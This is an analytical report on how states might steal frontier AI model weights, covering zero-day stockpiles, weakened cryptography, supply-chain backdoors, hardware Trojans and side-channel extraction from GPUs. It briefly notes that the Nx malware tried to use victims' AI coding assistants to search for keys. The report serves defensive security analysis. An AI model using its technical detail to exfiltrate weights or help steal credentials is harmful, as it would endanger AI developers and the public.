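The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that leaked CIA documents known as Vault 7 described zero-days that gave access to iPhones and Android phones, to Windows, Mac and Linux computers, and to several makes of router and web browser. This is probably the best public evidence that a single agency has held many such flaws. An agency with a collection like this could hope to have something that works on almost any office network.

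Individual cases are harder to prove. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the most popular encryption software of the time that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and used it. Soghoian notes that the NSA denied this, and outsiders still can't tell whether the report was true.

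Experts could reasonably disagree about which states have access to zero-days at scale. The evidence is strong for China and the United States. A state without a large security industry would have to spy on researchers' conversations or buy from companies. Google attributed about half of the zero-days that it found attackers using in 2023 and 2024 to commercial vendors with government customers, so buying is common, but a buyer gets only a few flaws at a time. Experts may also have meant different things by access, since 50 bug reports, 50 working exploits and 12 complete attack chains would give a state very different capabilities.

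The count of detected flaws doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves out every flaw that a state used without getting caught and every one it hasn't used yet. From 2014, Google's researchers recorded an average of 30 zero-days a year that attackers had used before the vendor knew. A sceptic could take that figure, which covers attackers worldwide, as a sign that nobody has many to spare.

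### Flaws with more than one owner

A state that keeps a flaw secret can't be sure that no one else knows about it. RAND reports that Chinese state hackers have several times obtained flaws known to the NSA, years before the flaws became public. In the best-known case, they acquired a flaw called EpMe and used it at least four years before its discovery.

EpMe shows that a state can also build up a stock of flaws by taking them from a rival that does better research. It also shows how a government's secrecy can hurt its own companies. If the NSA keeps quiet about a flaw in software that an American AI company uses, the company stays exposed to everyone else who has found or copied the flaw. DeSombre Bernsen finds that cases of more than one party holding the same flaw are increasing, and concludes that governments can almost never be sure a capability is theirs alone. The SL5 proposals rely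 on help from security agencies, so companies would benefit if those agencies disclosed more of the flaws they know about.

### What AI has changed

Attackers can use AI to find more flaws each year, and defenders can use it to find the same flaws sooner. If defenders cut the life of a flaw from five years to six months, a service that adds ten a year would have a stock of five flaws instead of 50. It would have to add 100 a year to keep its stock at 50.

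In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

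If that is right, AI first made it easier to turn known flaws into working attacks. This would most help a state that sees many bug reports but lacks the people to write exploits for them all. China's reporting law could put it in that position. DeSombre Bernsen found in 2025 that China's hacking industry was closely tied to its AI institutions, and that its private companies were using AI in cyber operations. But Epoch's review is six months old, and developers have released stronger models since.

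Better exploits also make slow updates more dangerous. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. RAND notes that after a flaw in companies' remote-access products is fixed, attackers often exploit it within days. An AI tool that writes the exploit in hours would leave defenders even less time. Finding a flaw first therefore helps defenders only if they can also write, test and install the fix quickly. Makers of phones and browsers send updates straight to their users, but a data centre may have to stop valuable work to update the software that runs its chips.

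AI companies also rely on unusually vulnerable software. In 2024, RAND found that researchers kept reporting serious flaws in the drivers for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and that no public programmes paid people to find them. Standard tools such as PyTorch depend on so many other pieces of software that they are unlikely to be secure. A flaw called LeftoverLocals, disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including model weights. Both defenders and attackers should be able to find many such flaws quickly with AI tools.

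### A forged certificate

Encryption itself can also have flaws. Until this month, the best-known state attack of this kind was Flame, spy software discovered in 2012. Its makers exploited a weakness in MD5, a method for reducing any file to a short fingerprint. When an authority signs a digital certificate, which vouches for someone's identity, it signs the fingerprint. The weakness let Flame's makers create a harmless certificate and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, so a signature on the first was also valid for the second. In this way they got a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft and used it to spread Flame.

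Academics had publicly demonstrated a similar forgery in 2008. Flame shows that a state will put effort into attacking encryption, but a defender who had stopped using MD5 in time would have been safe from the attack.

Intelligence services have sometimes been far ahead of the public, too. Academics published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that works against most older ciphers, in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, when the NSA already knew of it. According to RAND, the agency used its knowledge to strengthen the US encryption standard of the time and kept the reason secret. This lead of more than ten years is good evidence that a state can know things about encryption that nobody else does, but it is weaker evidence about today, when many more people study the subject in public.

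RAND considers attacks on the foundations of encryption very costly and rare, and expects only a few states to manage them. But a state that has such an attack could easily use it 10,000 times a year. The Logjam flaw, published in 2015, shows why. Many servers used the same large prime numbers to agree on secret keys, and most of the work of breaking such a connection depends only on the prime. A state could do that enormous computation once, then break each further connection with little extra work. Decrypting intercepted messages is also less risky than using a software exploit, because it doesn't require access to the victim's machines.

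### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

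Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected methods or publish how they found the weaknesses.

Some early coverage confused this with a result that Anthropic had published on 30 November, in which unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers found the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The companies say the two discoveries are unrelated.

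In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In this kind of encryption, everyone knows a starting point P on a curve. The user picks a secret number k and publishes the point Q = kP, the sum of k copies of P. Computing Q is quick, but working back from Q to k on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best published general method.

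Valsorda's main clue is a list of methods that the NSA told operators to look for. It includes the common 256-bit curves but not RSA, the other method widely used on the web. But the list may only repeat current rules, which don't allow any of the listed methods in US national security systems, and the NSA didn't say that anyone had weakened them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

The NSA's treatment of RSA supports Valsorda better. The agency accepts 2,048-bit RSA as a stopgap for some old systems but makes no similar exception for 256-bit curves, which are slightly stronger by the usual estimates. That would be odd if the NSA still trusted those estimates, though it may have more old equipment that uses RSA.

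Soghoian also collects hints from others. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that the curve P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says the company was briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warning. Together, these statements make a weakness in 256-bit curves more likely than not, but they don't show whether anyone can exploit it.

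### Who could use such an attack

Cryptographers call an encryption method broken once someone finds an attack faster than the method should allow, even if nobody could carry out the attack. The times below are rounded and assume a very large computer that can test 10¹⁸ possibilities a second.

| Steps the attack needs | Time on that computer |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | Ten trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
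| 2⁸⁰ | Two weeks |

An attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would alarm cryptographers but be useless to spies. One that needed 2⁸⁰ would still be far too expensive for criminals, but a major power could use it on a few important keys. Valsorda suggests that the phrase "immediate and widespread" may describe roughly this second kind of attack, which barely works and which few organisations can pay for. That would reassure most of the public but not an AI company, because the few organisations that could pay are the states most likely to want its weights.

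A weakness in elliptic curves wouldn't directly decrypt a stored copy of the weights. Companies normally encrypt stored files with a method that doesn't rely on curves and uses the same secret key to lock and unlock the file. The 256-bit keys that RAND recommends are of this kind and are unrelated to 256-bit curves. But curves often protect the connections over which people send keys, passwords and sometimes the weights themselves. Computers also use curves to check who is logging in and whether a software update is genuine, so a state that could break them might forge an update, much as Flame's makers did.

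The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, so the state may already have some of what it needs. Weights recorded in transit between two data centres this year might be outdated by the time anyone decrypts them, and recording terabytes without knowing which ones matter is expensive. Passwords and keys, however, are much smaller and can stay valid for years.

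Cryptographers had studied these systems in public for decades without reporting the weaknesses. Experts who suspected that states might know of unpublished attacks were therefore right that there were unreported weaknesses to find, though the episode doesn't show that any state found them. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. He adds that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption, so the agency may not have had to ask anyone outside before keeping such a discovery secret.

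The discovery makes these unreleased models more tempting to steal, because anyone who stole the weights of one could use it to look for the same weaknesses and perhaps others. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also note that "American labs are not the only research labs". If foreign developers can make the same discovery with their own models, keeping the methods secret will help only for a limited time.

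### Replacing the mathematics

A vendor can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to fix, because every organisation that uses the method has to replace it, and old and new systems have to keep working together in the meantime. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to protect the exchange of keys in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace digital signatures in them, and until 2035 to finish everything else. After the December warning, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

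Key exchange should be replaced first, because that protects new traffic from anyone who is recording it. Many systems can already use a hybrid of an elliptic curve and a post-quantum method. An attacker has to break both, which gives some protection if the newer mathematics turns out to have a weakness. Anthropic said that its November result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics that the new standards use. Valsorda concludes the opposite, that people should trust the new standards more if this is the best the AI companies could do against them.

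Signatures are harder to replace. As long as a system still accepts one old key as proof of identity, an attacker who can break that key can get in, however many others the company has replaced. Some equipment has its encryption built in for its whole working life, so the owner would have to buy new hardware. Soghoian worries that organisations in a panic will rush the change without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing the year 2000 bug, and take down important systems. An AI company has a further reason to be careful, because engineers who replace every key and certificate within a few months will make mistakes, and attackers can exploit a misconfigured server much more easily than they can break elliptic-curve cryptography.

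## Products altered before they reach the target

A company can also install a weakness itself by using a product that someone altered before it arrived. In a supply chain attack, the attacker gets into a supplier and uses its software, hardware or access to reach the real target. A deliberate backdoor is a weakness that someone builds into a product or security standard on purpose.

RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation (OC5) a 5 for three of these methods: tampering with the services and equipment a company uses, tampering with outside code that the company builds into its own, and the AI-specific version of the attack. They gave even crime syndicates a 4 for all three. But they gave an OC5 operation only a 2 for deliberate backdoors in the systems that control access.

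### Why one scores 5 and the other 2

A supply chain attacker has far more places to try. RAND's list of services and equipment includes GPUs, the wiring in the walls, printers, chat programs and security keys. Suppose a company relies on 200 suppliers and outside software packages, and a state has a 2% chance of compromising each one. If those chances are independent, the state has a 98% chance of compromising at least one.

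A state that wants to weaken an encryption standard has to influence the few people who write it, get the result past cryptographers who study such standards for years, and hope the target adopts it. The state's own government may use the same standard, so the weakness has to be one that only that state can exploit. According to RAND, putting backdoors in widely used infrastructure is extremely difficult for everyone except a few states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies. Even the NSA has had mixed success with such backdoors.

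The gap between the scores is probably too wide, though, because the two methods overlap. RAND uses the same case, the Swiss company Crypto AG, as an example of both. The 5 for services and equipment also covers too many things. A state that could almost certainly compromise a company's chat program would earn a 5 whether or not it could alter a GPU. This may explain how supply chain attacks could get the top score even though the experts disagreed about them.

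RAND's 2026 study of how to protect AI companies' ideas rated software and hardware supply chain attacks separately. Software attacks scored high for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because so much AI development depends on open-source code that anyone can contribute to. The study's experts thought compromising hardware was much harder for the two weakest classes, which lack physical access and contacts in manufacturing, but this doesn't show how hard it is for a state.

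### A genuine signature on an altered update

The best-known software case began at SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. Customers let Orion monitor most of their systems and trusted updates that carried SolarWinds' digital signature. SolarWinds, in turn, trusted the machines that turned its source code into the finished product.

The attackers got into the machines that SolarWinds used to build its Orion software. In early 2020, their malware added a backdoor while SolarWinds was building a new version, so a programmer who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered version, and customers' computers accepted it because the signature was genuine.

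About 18,000 organisations installed a backdoored update. The attackers went further into a little over 200 of them, including Microsoft, Cisco, several US government departments and the security firm FireEye. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. In some networks, RAND notes, the attackers then forged the tokens that prove a user's identity to Microsoft's cloud services, so a flaw in one supplier's product gave them access to another's.

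The attackers used only about 1% of the openings they had created, which helped them stay hidden until December 2020, when FireEye investigated a breach of its own network and traced it to Orion. An AI company that found the backdoor would have had to check every system that Orion could reach, though the backdoor alone would not have shown that anyone had stolen its weights.

### How a helpful volunteer gained control

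The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 exploited trust in a person. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux, the operating system on most servers. One volunteer maintained it. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should accept help. The maintainer eventually let Jia Tan publish new versions.

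In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release of XZ Utils with a backdoor. Most of the harmful code was in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public source code. Some versions of Linux load part of XZ Utils into the program that handles remote logins. On those machines, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run any command.

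RAND describes the XZ Utils backdoor as a backdoor in a login utility that a maintainer incorporated unknowingly. That understates the problem, since the person who added it was by then a maintainer of XZ Utils, and the login program's own developers had done nothing wrong. The companies that package Linux, not those developers, had made the login program depend on XZ Utils.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached only test and early-release versions of the main Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. More than two years of patient work suggests a state, but a small team could have carried it out. That fits the experts' view that this kind of attack doesn't require an OC5 operation.

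### Packages that AI developers install

Attackers have also tampered with software made for AI. In the last week of December 2022, they replaced a component of PyTorch-nightly, a test version of the standard tool for building AI models, with a malicious package. According to RAND, the package stole sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to assemble software. The code looked for passwords and keys, and it tried to use AI coding assistants already on the victim's computer to help it search. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send queries to many companies' AI models. They gained the ability to publish them through a compromised security scanner that the project ran automatically. A programmer noticed the attack when a fault in the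 malicious code crashed a computer.

None of these cases is known to have led to stolen frontier weights. But the thieves were collecting AI developers' passwords and cloud keys, which an attacker needs for the next step toward stealing weights.

A company can protect itself to some extent by waiting a week before installing a new version, because other users often discover a malicious package within hours. But the delay also leaves known flaws unfixed, and it fails against a patient attacker. RAND cites a package called event-stream, which carried Bitcoin-stealing code for nearly two months in 2018 and reached 8 million downloads, and the Orion backdoor lasted even longer.

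Another defence is for several parties to build a program from the same source code and compare the results. This would probably have exposed the alteration at SolarWinds, where the source code was clean. It would not catch harmful code that a maintainer puts into the source itself. Someone has to read the code to find that, and most organisations depend on far more outside code than they can read.

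### When the seller is the spy

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a company that sold cipher machines to governments. They had it weaken the encryption in its devices, which according to RAND gave them classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. The operation became fully public only in 2020.

The customers trusted a supplier in a neutral country and couldn't see who owned it. The Soviet Union and China, the most important targets, never bought the machines. The case supports both sides of the dispute, because a deliberate backdoor worked for decades against many governments but failed against those that built their own equipment.

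A more recent example is TETRA, a radio standard that police forces around the world use. RAND reports that from 1995 an export version had a backdoor that limited the encryption key to 32 bits, and that outsiders disclosed it only in 2023. A 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer that tests a million a second needs at most 72 minutes to find the right one. The backdoor is crude because anyone who notices it can use it.

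The Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator had a much more selective one. Computers need random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it computes sQ, from which it takes its random output, and sP, from which it takes its next secret number. An outsider who sees the output can't work out s. But suppose the people who chose the points know a number d for which P = dQ. Then they can compute

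d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

They can therefore calculate the next secret number from one output, and with it every later output. The generator discards 16 bits of each result, so they have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is quick.

NIST included the generator in a standard in 2006. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor the following year, but the standard remained in place until after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013. In a blog post, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the mathematician Cook (2026) treats it as fact that the NSA inserted the backdoor, while RAND says only that reports allege it. Nobody outside the agency has shown that the NSA knew d. Cook's reading still seems right, because the leaked documents described an NSA programme to influence such standards, and the design is hard to explain otherwise.

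The NSA succeeded in getting the generator into a standard and into some products, but specialists became suspicious almost at once. A state that puts a backdoor into a widely used product also can't be sure that nobody else will alter it for their own use. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered that someone had altered the code in its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the firewalls' point Q, so whoever chose the new point could probably decrypt the firewalls' traffic.

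### The seeds that came from a clock

Dual_EC_DRBG made people suspect other standards that the NSA had helped to write, especially the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. A hash function, which scrambles any input into an unpredictable number, turns a starting number called a seed into one of the values that define each curve. This prevents anyone from choosing a weak curve directly. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried trillions of them until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

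In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that someone had made the seeds by starting an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and using its output. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by reimplementing the method and reproducing the seeds. The clock times fall in 1997 and 1998. Before these findings, the usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds by hashing a joke about deserving a pay rise and then forgotten the wording.

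The finding greatly reduces how much cheating was possible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so anyone who took the first valid curve from each possible clock time would have had about 63 million to choose from. If one curve in a trillion had a hidden weakness, the chance of finding one among them would have been about 0.006%. The method produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda couldn't find out why some were left out. But skipping half of the candidates would give someone cheating very little extra choice.

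This makes a planted weakness in these curves much less plausible, but it is little evidence of whether the curves are strong. The mathematical weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 may affect every curve of this size, including those chosen honestly. If the NSA knew of such a weakness in 1997, it did not need to pick special seeds.

### Equipment opened on the way

States have certainly tampered with hardware during delivery. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document from Snowden's leaks on how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and network equipment, took them to a secret workshop, installed devices for remote access, and sent them on to the customers. A photograph shows staff opening a box from the network company Cisco. In the document, the agency calls the method one of its most productive. This is strong evidence because the agency wrote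 the document for its own staff.

Bloomberg made a bigger claim in October 2018, on much weaker evidence. It said that Chinese spies had arranged for tiny chips to be added to circuit boards as they were being made for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021. RAND lists the episode among its examples, with the word "allegedly".

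Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards in eight years, which is surprising if they really were in the data centres of 30 companies. A board would be harder to explain away than a log entry. The story might still be partly true, for instance if the real alteration was in the boards' software, but it shouldn't count for much in estimating what China can do.

The two accounts also describe different operations. Intercepting a delivery affects one customer, chosen by the agency, while altering a product at the factory reaches many customers, any of whom might discover it. For an attack on a single AI company, interception seems the better method, and building AI data centres involves many deliveries that spies could intercept. IAPS warns that an attacker could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems as well as computers. It considers parts made in China especially risky but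 doesn't assume that parts from elsewhere are safe.

### A chip that broadcasts its own weights

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip's design. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues built one that sends a model's weights out by Wi-Fi, which they describe in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025). It was meant for small wireless devices that run an AI model. The attacker would be the chip's designer, its manufacturer, or someone who pays one of them.

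Wi-Fi sends data in frames, and each frame opens with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver lock on to the signal. The Trojan reads one byte of the weights from memory and hides it in that pattern by weakening some of the pattern's frequencies by up to 15%. An ordinary receiver uses the pattern to synchronise and then discards it. The attacker's receiver, which can be 30 to 50 metres away indoors, measures the differences and collects the weights a byte at a time. Ordinary communication worked as well as before, and the Trojan used only about 1% more of the chip's logic.

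Barbaza and colleagues tested it with four models, one of them in two versions.

| Model | Task | Size | Time to leak once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, compressed | Reads handwritten digits | 61 KB | 20 seconds |
| LeNet5 | Reads handwritten digits | 247 KB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Finds objects in pictures | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Gesture network | Recognises hand and arm movements | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
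| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifies pictures | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

These times were calculated rather than measured. A busy connection sends one frame about every 322 microseconds, which gives a rate of about 3,105 bytes a second. With a strong signal, one pass was enough for a perfect working copy of every model. With a signal just good enough for fast Wi-Fi, the attacker would need up to nine passes and a majority vote on each bit, so the largest model would take almost 18 hours to copy.

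The prototype also wasn't a complete chip. It ran on two programmable radio boards that had no room for an AI processor, so the researchers fed in the weights from outside. They showed that the hidden radio channel works, but not that anyone could secretly build the whole circuit into a commercial product.

In a data centre, by contrast, the servers that run frontier models exchange data by cable, and their AI chips normally have no Wi-Fi transmitter for a Trojan to use. The size of the weights is an even bigger obstacle, because sending a terabyte at 3,105 bytes a second would take about ten years. A 32-byte encryption key would take about a hundredth of a second, but a state would have to alter a chip that handles keys and find a way to get the key out of the building.

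### Can a buyer check a chip?

Barbaza and colleagues considered the known ways to find such a Trojan and concluded that a buyer without the chip's design files has almost no chance. The buyer can grind the chip down and photograph each layer, but this destroys the chip, and without the original design there is nothing reliable to compare the photographs with. Tests that try to trigger hidden circuits need a detailed model of the chip. Measuring power use or radio emissions requires comparison with a chip known to be clean. A neural network trained on recorded transmissions can detect this kind of hidden channel but may miss a new kind.

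Makers of AI chips keep their designs secret, so most buyers are in this position. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence. The regulator may have had political reasons for the accusation, but neither side could settle the matter with a test that outsiders could repeat.

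An AI company that designs its own chips, as Google does, is better off because it has the design files and can compare finished chips with them to look for additions made at the factory. The formal verification that RAND recommends for SL5 is also valuable, but it covers the design, not the finished chip.

Taking apart a random sample of chips, which destroys them, is more likely to reveal an alteration made to every chip than one made to only a few. If a factory altered every chip, a capable laboratory could discover this from the first one it took apart. But if a spy agency altered ten chips in a delivery of 100,000, a company that destroyed 1,000 at random would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost $30 million.

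Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware, is easier to check. A company can erase what arrived and install a fresh copy from the maker, and many modern chips can report which version they are running. These measures help protect against firmware altered in transit. But the report comes from the chip under suspicion, and a valid signature shows only that the maker approved the software, as SolarWinds did with its tampered update. RAND also notes that thieves have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys, and that a breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte revealed firmware flaws that put millions of data-centre servers at risk.

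A buyer can't fully verify a modern AI chip today, and can verify its firmware only by trusting the maker. Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody has publicly found a malicious circuit in an AI chip, but that is weak reassurance if buyers have no reliable way to look for one. A company that takes the risk seriously has to assume that some of its hardware may be compromised, and make sure that no single compromised chip can access both secret data and a way to send it out.

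## Signals that leak from hardware, and chips that are opened

A chip can leak secrets even if nobody has tampered with it. The electricity it uses, the time it takes, and the heat and faint radio waves it gives off can all vary slightly with the data it is processing. An attacker who measures these signals can sometimes work out the data. These side-channel attacks were among the methods that divided RAND's experts most.

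### How calculations leak

In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives the example of RSA, an encryption method that raises one number to the power of another, secret one. Computers do this by squaring and multiplying. Suppose the secret power is 13, which is 1101 in binary. The computer starts with a number m and goes through the remaining digits, 1, 0 and 1. It squares at every digit, and when the digit is 1 it also multiplies by m:

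m → m² → m³ → m⁶ → m¹² → m¹³

Squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electricity, so someone who records the power use can see the sequence "square, multiply, square, square, multiply" and read the secret digits from it.

Programs that share a machine can spy on each other without measuring equipment. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, let the victim run, and then time how long its data takes to reload. The data that reloads slowly shows which parts of the cache the victim used. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of such attacks, traces them to a 1996 paper on timing by the cryptographer Paul Kocher and lists many that recovered encryption keys.

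Sound leaks information too. RAND cites a 2023 paper in which researchers identified passwords from the sound of typing, recorded by a nearby phone. An attacker who put malware on an employee's personal phone might get a company password this way. This is much easier than measuring a chip in a data centre, but a company can largely defeat it by requiring a hardware security key as well as a password.

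### TEMPEST and four decades of secrecy

TEMPEST was the US government's code name for its work on leaking signals, and people now also use it for the attacks and for the standards that protect against them. According to an NSA history declassified in 2007, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed in 1943 that a cipher machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. The Army was sceptical, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from a military code centre in New York and recorded its signals. Within hours they had recovered about three-quarters of the text.

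Other intelligence services applied the same idea to sound. RAND describes a CIA operation that picked up signals from an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the embassy. Peter Wright, a former officer of Britain's security service MI5, described a similar 1956 British operation against the Egyptian embassy in London.

The public learned how such attacks work only in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published the first unclassified paper on them. He showed that a modified television could pick up the picture on a computer screen from a distance. Governments had therefore been about four decades ahead of the public, a much longer lead than the NSA is known to have had in code-breaking mathematics. The equipment has since become cheap. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

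This history is a good reason to take officials seriously when they say that side channels work, but it is weaker evidence about AI chips. The cipher machine of 1943 handled one character at a time, while a modern GPU does thousands of calculations at once, whose signals overlap. As with encryption, governments are also less likely to have a long secret lead now that academics study side channels in public.

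### Five hundred years or a quarter of a second

Suppose a side channel leaks 1,000 bits per second, a round number for illustration. Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits, so copying them would take

16 trillion / 1,000 = 16 billion seconds, or about 500 years.

A 256-bit encryption key would take 256 / 1,000 seconds, or about a quarter of a second.

An attacker may not need the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of its size, because models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous.

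| Leak rate (bits per second) | 2 terabytes | 200 gigabytes | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 507 years | 51 years | 0.26 seconds |
| 15,500 | 33 years | 3.3 years | 0.02 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 185 days | 19 days | Under a millisecond |

Using many taps would also speed up the copying. A large model is spread over many chips, so 50 taps, each reading a different part at 1,000 bits per second, could copy 200 gigabytes in about a year. But the attacker would have to keep 50 receivers hidden in a guarded building throughout, and the model might be outdated by the end.

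According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, but an attacker can steal a key instead. This probably explains part of the experts' disagreement, since those who imagined stealing a key would give a higher score than those who imagined copying the weights. RAND counts a stolen key as a success, which favours the higher score.

To use a decryption key, an attacker also needs an encrypted copy of the weights, such as a backup, a discarded disk or recorded traffic between two sites. If the weights never leave a guarded network in any form, the attacker still has to get terabytes of data out. A stolen login key can be useful without a copy, but at SL3 it would only give access to a narrow interface that doesn't output the weights.

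The attacker also has to measure the chip while it is using the key, but decrypting a large file provides many chances to do so. The usual method for encrypting files works on blocks of 16 bytes, so decrypting two terabytes with one key uses that key 125 billion times. A company can reduce this exposure by splitting the file into many pieces and encrypting each with a separate key.

### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

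The most detailed experiments on weights come from Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*. They attacked two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, which companies build into cameras, drones and robots. A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the chip has to do this in steps:

new sum = old sum + weight × input

If the attacker knows the input and the old sum, only the weight is unknown. A 16-bit weight had about 35,000 plausible values. For each one, the researchers calculated how many bits in the chip's memory would change at that step, and compared this prediction with millions of recordings of the chip's radio emissions. The prediction for the correct value matched best. With that value they could calculate the new sum and move on to the next weight.

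Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended this to Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the computation in language models. They also looked for leakage from a language model at a distance. In late 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University had published TPUXtract, an attack that recovers a neural network's layout from a small Google accelerator. In the best recent test on a data-centre chip, *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) used only software to spy on another user of an Nvidia GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU.

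| Experiment | Target | How the attackers measured | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Radio probe on the opened board, with a laboratory oscilloscope | Weights from an image classifier, after 1 to 10 days of recording |
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Radio probe close to the chip | The network's layout, at about three hours per layer, but no weights |
| Kraken, close up | Jetson Orin Nano | Radio probe directly above the bare chip | Weights from a two-layer test network |
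| Kraken, at a distance | RTX 4090, a graphics card for PCs, running a language model | From 100 cm away, through glass | Detectable leakage, including a proof of concept for weights |
| PAGE404 | GH200 | A program in another partition of the same chip | Which language model was running, with about 90% accuracy, and the length of the prompt to within about 5 tokens |

None of these comes close to copying a frontier model. In *BarraCUDA*, each 16-bit weight took about six minutes of computing after the recording was finished. A two-terabyte model at that precision has a trillion weights, so the computing alone would take about 11 million years. The work is easy to divide among many machines, but even a million of them would need about 11 years.

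Better methods will bring this down. *Kraken* needs fewer recordings because it models all 32 calculations that a GPU runs together and combines several steps that use the same weight. The attacker also has much less work to do if the victim changed only a few weights of a public model. This threatens companies that customise open models, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep all the weights of their best models secret.

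### From a workbench to a data hall

The *BarraCUDA* attackers removed the heatsink, knew the network's layout and inputs, and practised on an identical board. In a data centre, the chips sit under cooling equipment in closed racks, next to thousands of others doing similar work. The number of recordings an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the noise, so ten times as much noise would turn ten days of recording into almost three years.

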